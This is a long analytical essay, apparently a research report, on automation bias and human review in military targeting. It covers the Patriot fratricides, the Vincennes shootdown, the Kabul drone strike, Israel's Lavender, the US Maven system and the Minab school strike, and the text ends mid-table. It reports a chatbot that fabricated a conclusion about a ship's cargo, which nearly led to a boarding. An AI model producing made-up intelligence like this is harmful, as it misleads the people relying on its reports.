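Much less is public about the F/A-18 than about the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, examined all three incidents but published only a summary of its classified report. According to SpaceNews, the panel thought Patriot had too much autonomy and operators should have been more involved in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the lack of a way to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. The panel called the underlying problem "not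 exactly a surprise", in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and wondered why nobody had fixed it.

Patriot has two engagement modes. In automatic mode, it fires at threats unless someone stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, but a person has to order each engagement. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. But Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified aircraft.

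John Hawley, a psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s, analysed this problem in *Patriot Wars*, published by the think tank CNAS in 2017. He had found that the human side of automation was often the hardest to fix. He argues that training determines how much control a crew really has. An operator who doesn't know enough to question the computer's proposal contributes only a button press. Kahn and colleagues quote the conclusion that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

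An Army briefing supports the part about training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports the briefing's finding that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had atrophied. Greater skill might have helped an operator who had good information, but it is less clear that it would have saved the Tornado, since even an expert would have seen little more than a missile symbol and no IFF reply.

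### Similar machines in the Army and the Navy

Much like Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system tracks aircraft and missiles, identifies them by rules that the crew can switch on or off, and can fire without a human order. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services organise the work around these systems.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies an aircraft | The system, in its default mode | Several qualified sailors, who can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
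| Training | Mostly rote drills, with trust in the system | Emphasis on the watch team's responsibility, with warnings that equipment can fail |
| Failure the comparison uses | Friendly aircraft, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's arrangements favoured decisions made by the machine, while the Navy's favoured decisions made by people, and that both approaches can fail. The comparison is good evidence that a service can choose how much its staff rely on a system. It is weak evidence of which choice is safer, because the two systems did different jobs and nobody has counted how many aircraft each tracked without incident.

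Kahn and colleagues take the warnings about equipment from a 1991 Navy manual, which dates from three years after the crew of an Aegis ship shot down the airliner, so the manual may not describe what that crew had learned. Under the same manual, sailors must assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and they get no correct IFF response. A Navy crew who followed this rule would have treated the silent Tornado as hostile too.

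### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in the command centre. During the fight, Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. The Navy had warned its ships that Iran had just moved F-14 fighters there.

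Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his report and comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. Fogarty's team compared the testimony with tapes from the ship's computers. Times below are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

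| Time | What the system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, heading for the ship | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, about 6,200 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor reported a military IFF code, and another man tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 28 miles, over 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship told headquarters it would fire at 20 miles, while an officer called out that it might be an airliner |
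| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | Captain Will Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, about 11,200 feet, climbing | A petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | The ship fired two missiles |

All 290 people on board died. Rogers had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

The "F-14" label came from a mistake with an IFF (identification friend or foe) reader. The device picked up signals from a chosen area, which did not follow the aircraft unless the operator moved it. The supervisor had left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. He probably received the code of a military aircraft on the ground there, carried to the ship by unusual atmospheric conditions. The code appeared only once.

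The crew also took the aircraft's silence after repeated warnings as evidence of hostile intent, but it was much weaker evidence than it seemed in the command centre. Some warnings on the military frequency were addressed to an Iranian fighter or F-14, and the Navy had told its ships to call airliners on the civilian frequency instead. Warnings on the civilian frequency were addressed to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor that frequency. A month earlier, a British Airways crew had obeyed a similar challenge from another American ship, turned, and nearly hit another civilian aircraft.

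Even the base rate depended on which records were used. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times and airliners only twice. Ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look military, so these counts are weak evidence about an aircraft that has just left a shared airport, although anyone relying on them would have been almost certain that this one was military. Airliners were due to leave Bandar Abbas at six different times that day.

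### Too much trust in Aegis, or too little?

Writers have used the case as an example of both too much trust in a machine and too little. Suspicion first fell on Aegis, and Time reported that senior Navy officers feared for weeks that the system would be blamed, until leaks from the investigation pointed to its operators. Kahn and colleagues use it as a case of bias against automation, in which Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft and the crew failed to take this in.

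Fogarty's report gives the overtrust reading some support early in the sequence, when the supervisor accepted a code on his reader without checking where the device was pointing. However, it was crew members, not Aegis, who classified the aircraft as an F-14. They typed the label onto the large screen, where it looked like any other information from the system, so anyone who trusted it was trusting a colleague. The same can happen with a target folder that doesn't show which labels came from software and which from people.

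The opposite reading, that the crew rejected correct information from Aegis, fits the altitude but not the identification. The system's altitude figures were correct throughout and showed a steady climb. But Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. It held an IFF code of a kind that both military and civilian aircraft use, so it gave the crew no "civilian" label to reject.

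The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so Rogers relied on the air-warfare officer beside him. This officer had the correct figure on his console, but he passed on the petty officer's increasingly loud reports of a descent without looking at it. He later explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Relying on a trusted source without checking it is complacency, even when the source is a person, so "rejecting the data" describes his conduct poorly.

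It is still uncertain why the petty officer reported a descent. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have misread his display, or read out the falling distance, which others took for altitude. Two Navy medical officers proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously fits new information to that belief. That would be a strong form of anchoring on the F-14 label. The tapes are compatible with all of these explanations.

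Some of the crew's memories are also unreliable. Several men remembered an altitude of around 7,800 feet at about the time of the launch, but according to the tapes, the aircraft reached that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell into the sea. Airline pilots in the NASA experiments made a similar mistake when they remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there.

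Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. He also thought the crew would have acted the same way without the F-14 label, since the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

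Action bias does not explain the captain's decision very well. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile line he had set, then waited about another minute and a half because it was emitting none of the radar signals expected of an attacker. He fired because he believed that waiting longer would endanger his ship. Whether he was right, given the information he had, depends on the stakes and probabilities, and all three senior officers judged that he was.

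Officers on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and heard the report that it was an F-14, but their captain decided it was no threat. His reasons included its course, the lack of radar signals and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew took it for a regular pilgrim flight and said they had told an officer, who did not remember hearing this. The comparison is rough because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading towards it. It shows that a calmer crew could reach the right answer with similar information, but not that Rogers's crew could have done so.

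### Kabul: a wrong target without a targeting algorithm

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a strike cell in Qatar was looking for the next attacker. A suicide bomber had recently killed 13 US troops and 169 Afghans at Kabul airport, and there were many warnings of further attacks. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes how the cell wrongly identified Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, as a potential threat and followed his car around the city.

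The cell watched Ahmadi for eight hours. According to The Post Millennial, it believed that his white Toyota Corolla matched intelligence about an imminent attack and that it had to strike before the car got closer to the airport. The drone strike killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the operation for weeks before admitting that it was a "tragic mistake" (Michigan Public, 2021).

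Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he attributed the mistake to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence to fit existing beliefs. No public account of his findings mentions a targeting algorithm. The cell started from a human judgment that this was the car in the threat reports, so it could make the mistake without a machine to defer to.

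Eight hours of watching may have made the error worse. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the driver is an attacker, then sees the driver do eight things that an attacker and an aid worker are equally likely to do, such as stopping at a building or loading the car. An unbiased analyst would stay at 10 per cent. An analyst who judges each action to be one and a half times as likely from an attacker as from an aid worker would end at 74 per cent. More surveillance helps only if analysts can recognise when evidence is neutral or suggests that the driver is not an attacker.

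The pressure to act is harder to call a bias. If the cell feared a second bombing as deadly as the first, with 182 deaths, and a mistaken strike would kill ten people, then counting deaths alone would favour a strike at any probability above about 5 per cent. No reasonable reading of the law of war would allow soldiers to kill a man at so low a probability. The calculation also assumes that only a strike could stop the bomb. If guards at the airport or a later strike had a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, the threshold would rise to about 35 per cent. To show action bias in this case, one would need to know which alternatives the cell had and how likely it thought an attack was.

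| Case | Misleading label | Source of the label | Time available | Contrary evidence within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Anti-radiation missile | Software | About 1 minute | Very little |
| Iran Air 655 | F-14 | A crew member | Under 4 minutes | The altitude, on several consoles |
| Kabul | Car in the threat reports | The strike cell | 8 hours | Hours of video |

A machine supplied the misleading label in only one of the three cases. Staff may therefore have made some of the errors in AI-assisted strikes anyway, given the same intelligence and pressure. Mistakes made with AI systems, including those reported from Gaza and Iran, should be compared with the decisions of similar teams working without the software, not with those of an ideal analyst with unlimited time. The Kabul strike shows that the human error rate is above zero, but a single strike is not enough to estimate it.

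Software could have made the Kabul decision better or worse. A program that recognised children in the video might have stopped the strike, but one that searched for white Corollas would have found a great many in the city and might have given a wrong match a high confidence score.

### What an accident can reveal

Inquiries are most useful for establishing a sequence of events. Before Fogarty's investigation, Crowe told the public that the airliner was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted these claims with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor. Without the tapes, investigators might have believed the crew's sincere but mistaken testimony.

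Yet the investigators could not recover from these records what Rogers and his two senior advisers had done at their display consoles, which was the most important information. A log of an AI-assisted decision would need to show what each person had on the screen and when, as well as who approved the strike.

It is harder to establish why something happened than the order of events, and biases are especially easy to find afterwards. Almost any wrong belief held despite some contrary evidence can look like confirmation bias. To establish bias, an investigator has to show that the staff gave that evidence too little weight, not just that they were wrong. Said interviewed 29 people and may have done this, but his full report is classified. The public got a one-page summary, according to The Intercept (2021).

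Institutions also have reason to prefer explanations such as stress and bias, which spread the blame. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes Said describing an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. He found no individual criminally negligent. After the Vincennes shooting, Crist censured the air-warfare officer, but Crowe recommended withdrawing the censure and the defense secretary agreed. Stress and bias may still be the true explanations in both cases.

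Hindsight affects how investigators see the evidence. Said's review found that a child was visible two minutes before the Kabul strike. A reviewer who knows that children died will search the video for them, whereas the cell was watching for a bomber. Said acknowledged part of this difference, telling reporters that he had weeks to study data the cell had to assess in hours (quoted in Coffee or Die, *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). Investigators could reduce the problem by showing the footage to analysts who don't know the outcome, mixed with footage from strikes that hit the right target. If most of these analysts also missed the child, the cell's failure to see the child would be weak evidence that it was unusually careless.

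Accidents cannot provide error rates because investigators mostly study failures. The Defense Science Board called Patriot a "substantial success" in 2003. According to Fox News, its crews appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles as well as the two friendly aircraft. If these were all the hits, two in 11 were mistakes. The risk to a friendly aircraft, however, would be the two losses divided by the number of times the war's 54 Patriot batteries tracked a friendly aircraft, a number that must have been very large.

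Calculating a rate of automation bias would also require counting the times the system wrongly classified a friendly aircraft as hostile and the operators had enough evidence to notice. Suppose this happened 100 times and the operators correctly held their fire in 98 cases. The inquiries would cover only the two cases in which the operators trusted the system, so someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that operators always defer to it.

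Publicity also affects which cases are investigated. An air force notices when one of its aircraft fails to return, and a missing airliner makes international news. But a military that kills an unknown family in a remote place may record a successful strike and never investigate, as the Pentagon's initial defence of the Kabul strike suggests. Mistakes that are never investigated could outnumber those that are, and they could have different causes. To measure how often reviewers catch a system's errors, a force would have to investigate a random sample of its decisions, including strikes it called off and strikes it believes went well.

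## Reports from Gaza, Iran and the US Maven system

Israel and the United States have used AI decision support in large air campaigns since 2023. Most public information about how their officers reviewed the systems' recommendations comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. These witnesses may be truthful and well placed, but outsiders cannot question them or check their motives. Official statements have someone accountable for them, but they mostly describe the rules, which staff may not have followed. Hardly any named witness has described a review they carried out themselves.

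### Two accounts of Lavender

The fullest account of review in Gaza is Abraham's (2024) *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 that draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their claims, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. At one point, as many as 37,000 people scored high enough to become potential targets. Fortune said it could not verify these claims.

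Lavender reportedly marked people, and a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marked buildings. The Conversation describes a third tool from +972's reporting, called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list came home, often to his family.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a written reply to the Guardian. The table compares Abraham's account with the IDF's reply.

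| | Abraham's unnamed officers | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that marks suspected militants for attack | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack |
| What analysts had to check | Early in the war, little more than that the target was a man | Every target, independently, against legal definitions and the IDF's own restrictions |
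| Expected civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 allowed for each junior militant | A separate assessment for each target |
| Share of wrong identifications | About 10 per cent | No figure |

UPI (2024) reported that an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also defended Lavender by name. This confirms that the software exists, but it is unclear what it did and how closely people checked it.

Both accounts of checking could be accurate, because the IDF describes what its directives require and Abraham's officers describe what they did. A directive can require an independent examination while a unit spends 20 seconds on each name. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents both accounts, but fully reconciling them would require the unit's orders and logs, which are not public. RUSI also concludes that nobody can properly judge the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

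The conflicting accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile. The IDF says it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. But about a week after Abraham's article, the Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which an Israeli intelligence officer, introduced only as Colonel Yoav, described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. His description is close to an official statement, and it predates the controversy. The denial might still be literally true if the IDF means that an analyst, not the software, makes the identification.

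Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. One used mobile phone signals to monitor whether people had left parts of northern Gaza. A low count of phone signals can mean that a neighbourhood is empty or that its phones have no power. If planners start from that count when they forecast civilian deaths, anchoring would keep their forecasts too low even after someone reports people in the street. This effect is an inference, since no planner has described it publicly.

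### Where the 10 per cent comes from

The officers who spoke to Abraham said that about two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff judged that 90 per cent of the sample belonged to Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the list.

If this is right, the 90 per cent is a positive predictive value, not an overall accuracy rate, because the staff sampled only people the system had marked. A sample of 300 would estimate the true share to within about three or four percentage points. On a list of 37,000, a 10 per cent error rate means 3,700 people wrongly marked.

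The real number of mistakes could be higher. The checkers may have used the same phone records as the software and so repeated its mistakes. Hamas members are also a broader category than fighters, whom the law allows an army to attack. The officers said the length of the list depended on the score the army required. Suppose the staff tested a list of 20,000 people and found 90 per cent correct, and the army then lowered the required score and added 17,000 people, of whom 70 per cent were militants. Officers could still quote the 90 per cent figure, which would imply 3,700 mistakes in the longer list, when it would contain 7,100.

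The Washington Post reported in December 2024, also citing unnamed sources, that an internal Israeli audit had found that some language software misunderstood Arabic slang. An analyst who reads only the software's version of an intercepted call could not catch such an error, even by reading carefully.

### Twenty seconds, and who decided on them

Longreads (2024) quotes the passage on review that later writers have cited most. It reports that the army gave "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists, and that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had marked someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and that people in his position often served as a "rubber stamp".

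Checking the target's sex can catch some errors, such as when a militant's phone has passed to his wife. Suppose that of 100 people on the list, ten are mistakes and two of those are women. The check removes the two women, which raises the share of correct names from 90 to 92 per cent, but it leaves the other eight mistakes because it cannot distinguish male civilians from male militants.

By Abraham's account, commanders had tested the list, knew roughly how often it was wrong and told their staff that they could use it. An officer who then spends 20 seconds on a name is doing what the policy allows, and he may do so even if he thinks the machine is poor. If that is right, the 20 seconds are not good evidence of automation bias, although many writers treat them as proof. They would be good evidence if the officers had been free to take longer and had decided that the machine needed no checking.

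The commanders' decision looks more like accepting a risk than misplacing trust. By the formula for strikes, acting on a 90 per cent probability makes sense only if killing the wrong man is at most nine times as bad as killing the right one is good, without counting harm to anyone else in the house. Someone who finds this ratio abhorrent disagrees with the commanders' values. Better calibration would not change those values, because the commanders could know the error rate exactly and still accept it.

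A shortage of analysts does not obviously explain the speed either. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Five minutes each would take about 3,080 hours, which 40 analysts could do in under ten working days. A large army at war could probably find 40 analysts for a decision of this kind. The calculation shows only that longer reviews were feasible in principle, because the analysts would have had other work and some checks may have had to wait until the man was home.

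Individual bias may still have played a part. Common Dreams quotes an officer, "B.", who told +972 that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds". He added that they had carried out checks at first. In Abraham's full account, B. also says that at some point they came to rely on the system and checked only the target's sex. This change could reflect complacency or the arrival of the approval. A log with dates and review times could settle the question. Complacency would be the better explanation if reviews had become shorter before the approval, and the approval would be if they shortened overnight when it came.

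Commanders can also rely too much on a machine. If they lowered the required score without taking a new sample, they trusted the 90 per cent figure more than their evidence justified. This would be a form of automation bias among commanders, and analysts could not have corrected it by being more vigilant.

### What Maven does

The American counterpart is Maven, which began as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its two main parts. Computer-vision algorithms detect people and vehicles in images and video. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines drone, radar, satellite and text data on one screen. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests against its involvement.

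The best-known claim about Maven is that it lets 20 people do the work of about 2,000. It comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The study compared the corps' small targeting cell, which had practised with Maven in a series of exercises, with the cell of more than 2,000 people that had supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It therefore compares exercises with a war, and it considers output rather than correctness. If 20 people can process as many targets as 2,000 did, the human time per target falls by 99 per cent, for example from ten hours to six minutes. This does no harm if the lost time had gone into tasks such as copying coordinates between computers, but staff may also have used some of it to examine the target.

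The US military used Maven in combat long before the public debate about it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an American raid on the Islamic State's leader near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

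Barakat, a named witness, saw the attack but not what was on the Americans' screens. Maven's role became known only in 2026, through reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. If her account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people apparently judged it to be a threat. Automation bias is not needed to explain the deaths, because nobody would have noticed the men without the software. This resembles Shany and Shereshevsky's argument that software can increase killing by removing limits on what an army can find.

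Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, documented 64 strikes in Somalia attributed to US forces in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. Known civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79. These figures come from Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter that summarised Shabibi's investigation. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, but most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes.

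Other changes in Somalia in the same period could each have raised the number of deaths without Maven. The US government declared part of the country an area of active hostilities and loosened its targeting rules, officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and private contractors did more of the work. The number of strikes that Maven aided is classified, so outsiders cannot compare them with other strikes. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm as its advocates say it does, is better supported than his headline.

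### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon started an investigation in March, and officials who took part described its findings to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times also ran Bloomberg's story, under the title *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

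The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site's old classification went into Maven with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

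Officials have said much less. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which carried out the attack, said in March that AI tools could reduce hours of work to seconds. He also said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The retired general David Petraeus, who is well informed but was not there, believes that a human made the final decision on Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

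A United Nations fact-finding mission, which investigated separately, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission's 18-page report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

| Claim about Minab | Who supports it | How well established |
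|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | The UN mission and unnamed Pentagon investigators | Well, though Washington has not accepted responsibility |
| The site had visibly become a school | Commercial satellite images | Very well |
| The targeting database still listed it as military | Unnamed officials | Fairly well, since it explains the strike |
| Maven recommended it for the first day | Unnamed officials | An allegation from people close to the inquiry |
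| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials | An allegation that includes a judgment |
| A person made the final decision | Cooper in general terms, Petraeus as a belief | Likely, but no witness has described it |

The officials said some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. If the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound, even though the system had not been built to give one. That would be an omission error caused by overtrust. Unlike the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, staff also had contrary evidence within reach, because anyone who opened a recent image could have seen the playground.

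It is less clear that Maven made the Minab strike more likely. The wrong entry came from people and was years old. In 1999, with no AI involved, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases had not recorded its move to a new building. Former officials interviewed in March 2026 for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) blamed people and old data for the Minab strike rather than AI. To find out what Maven contributed, investigators would have to ask whether a slower process would have led someone to look at a more recent image.

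Several decisions by the Trump administration made that less likely. It demanded an overwhelming first attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Preparing target lists took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier wars, though each target still went through several stages of review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake.

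The strike is therefore poor evidence of action bias, because staff who prepare 1,000 targets because the president wants them need not have any personal preference for acting. Anchoring on the old military label is possible, but showing it would require evidence that someone saw the newer images and still adjusted their judgment too little. In the officials' account, the people choosing targets seem not to have looked at those images.

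The full report could answer some of this. In October, however, Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A draft House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. The Pentagon seems not to have released the report by late November. Around then, a US senator said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had any part in targeting in the war, but that she needed to know for a fact, according to *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* from Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet. Her remark is hard to reconcile with Cooper's statement in March, and it suggests that Congress had learned little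 in nine months.

### Asking a chatbot for reasons

A chatbot's user chooses the question, which creates a different problem from a label that appears unasked. Manson has reported that advisers warned that chatbots supply reasons for a strike the user already wants. Andrew Moore, CENTCOM's first AI adviser, gave an example in an interview summarised by Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state news outlet. An officer suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may have a military purpose. He asks an AI system for evidence that he is right. Within seconds it finds 15,000 items that appear to support him, but the house may still be the wrong one.

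This can happen even if the system invents nothing. To interpret the number 15,000, the officer needs to know how many items the same search would find for an ordinary house in the next street. If it would also find about 15,000, he has learned nothing about the house he suspects. Many of the items may also repeat one original report. He could run the search on ten randomly chosen houses or ask for evidence against his suspicion, and either would take only seconds more.

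Automation bias is a poor name for this, because the officer had made up his mind before he saw the machine's output. A researcher who counted how often advice changed people's decisions would find no deference here. The harm is that the output turns his hunch into near certainty. Moore is a named and well-placed source, but he was describing what could happen and cited no actual strike.

In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN report *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Four unnamed sources told CNN that a military analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo and the chatbot had made up the conclusion, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese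 Ship*. The analyst missed the mistake, used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and stopped the operation before any violence occurred.

If the account is accurate, the analyst made a commission error. The commanders did not make one by trusting a machine, because the report looked like any other and they had no reason to think that a chatbot had written its conclusion. They therefore could not adjust their trust to account for the source. The crew of the Vincennes were in a similar position when a colleague's "F-14" label appeared on the large screen among the system's own data.

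A later check did catch the error, but very late. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and that neither the Pentagon nor the command involved had made an official statement. It adds that the US government has no single standard for verifying such tools' output.

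### The figures that are missing

No armed force appears to publish any of the records needed to judge whether officers in these wars relied too much on the software. Those records would include how often officers rejected its recommendations, how long they took to decide, which approved targets later proved wrong, and what happened to the targets they rejected.

A rejection rate is of little use unless investigators also know which rejections were right. Suppose reviewers reject 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and later evidence shows that 40 of the 50 were wrong. Investigators then examine a random 95 of the 950 approved targets and find two mistakes, which suggests about 20 among all the approvals. On that estimate, the reviewers caught about 40 of 60 errors and wrongly rejected ten valid targets, which is a respectable result. But with a sample of 95, the true number of mistaken approvals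 could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 70, so a force would need to examine several hundred approvals to be reasonably sure.

Outcomes for rejected targets are the hardest to collect, because the force has to keep following people it has decided not to attack. Its records will include a rejected man who later fires a rocket, but probably not one who goes on living as a civilian. Unless the force follows a random sample of rejected targets equally closely, the records will overstate how often its reviewers were too cautious.

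Review times become informative when the log also records the time available. An officer who takes 20 seconds may be complacent if he has five minutes, but probably not if he has 25 seconds. It would also help to know whether reviewers take longer when the folder contains evidence against the label. If they spend 20 seconds on every folder, they are probably not reading the evidence. The log should also record whether each label came from software or a person, something the recipients of the report on the Chinese ship could not tell.

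Some of these records may not exist. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, so ten answers are too few for a reliable percentage, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts.

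Armies have good reasons to keep individual targets secret, and an enemy might learn something from detailed error rates. Those reasons apply much less to a yearly rejection rate, or to figures shown only to an auditor with security clearance. Even the Minab report, if Congress gets it, will cover only one strike that went wrong. It may explain why nobody opened a recent image of the school, but it cannot show how many of the other targets struck that day had been checked.

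## Tests of training, interface design and review procedures

A remedy for automation bias should help officers match their reliance on software to its reliability, not just make them more suspicious of it. Researchers have tested several remedies on doctors, pilots, students and online workers, but very few on people deciding whether to strike.

### Answering before seeing the advice

An analyst who has seen the label "fighter" may interpret the footage to fit it. If she records her opinion before the label appears, the label cannot have influenced it, and the force learns what she would have decided without help.

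In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. When the radiologists recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's advice, they agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task. These results suggest that people may anchor on their own first answer instead of the AI's, which would help an expert using a poor system but hurt a novice using a good one.

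Answering before seeing a recommendation does not guarantee an independent final decision. Holbrook's students had all identified the image before receiving the robot's advice, and they still reversed most of the identifications it disagreed with. The recent experiments on targeting did not compare answering before the recommendation with answering after it.

Hiding the label may achieve little in a targeting cell, because an analyst knows that she receives folders only on people the system flagged. To keep her from guessing, the force would have to mix in folders on people the system did not flag. If these made up half the pile, she would have twice as much to read.

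### Prompts that make people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick judgment. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. In the simple designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

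The table shows how often participants picked out the right ingredient. The figures for correct suggestions come from calculation and are rough.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
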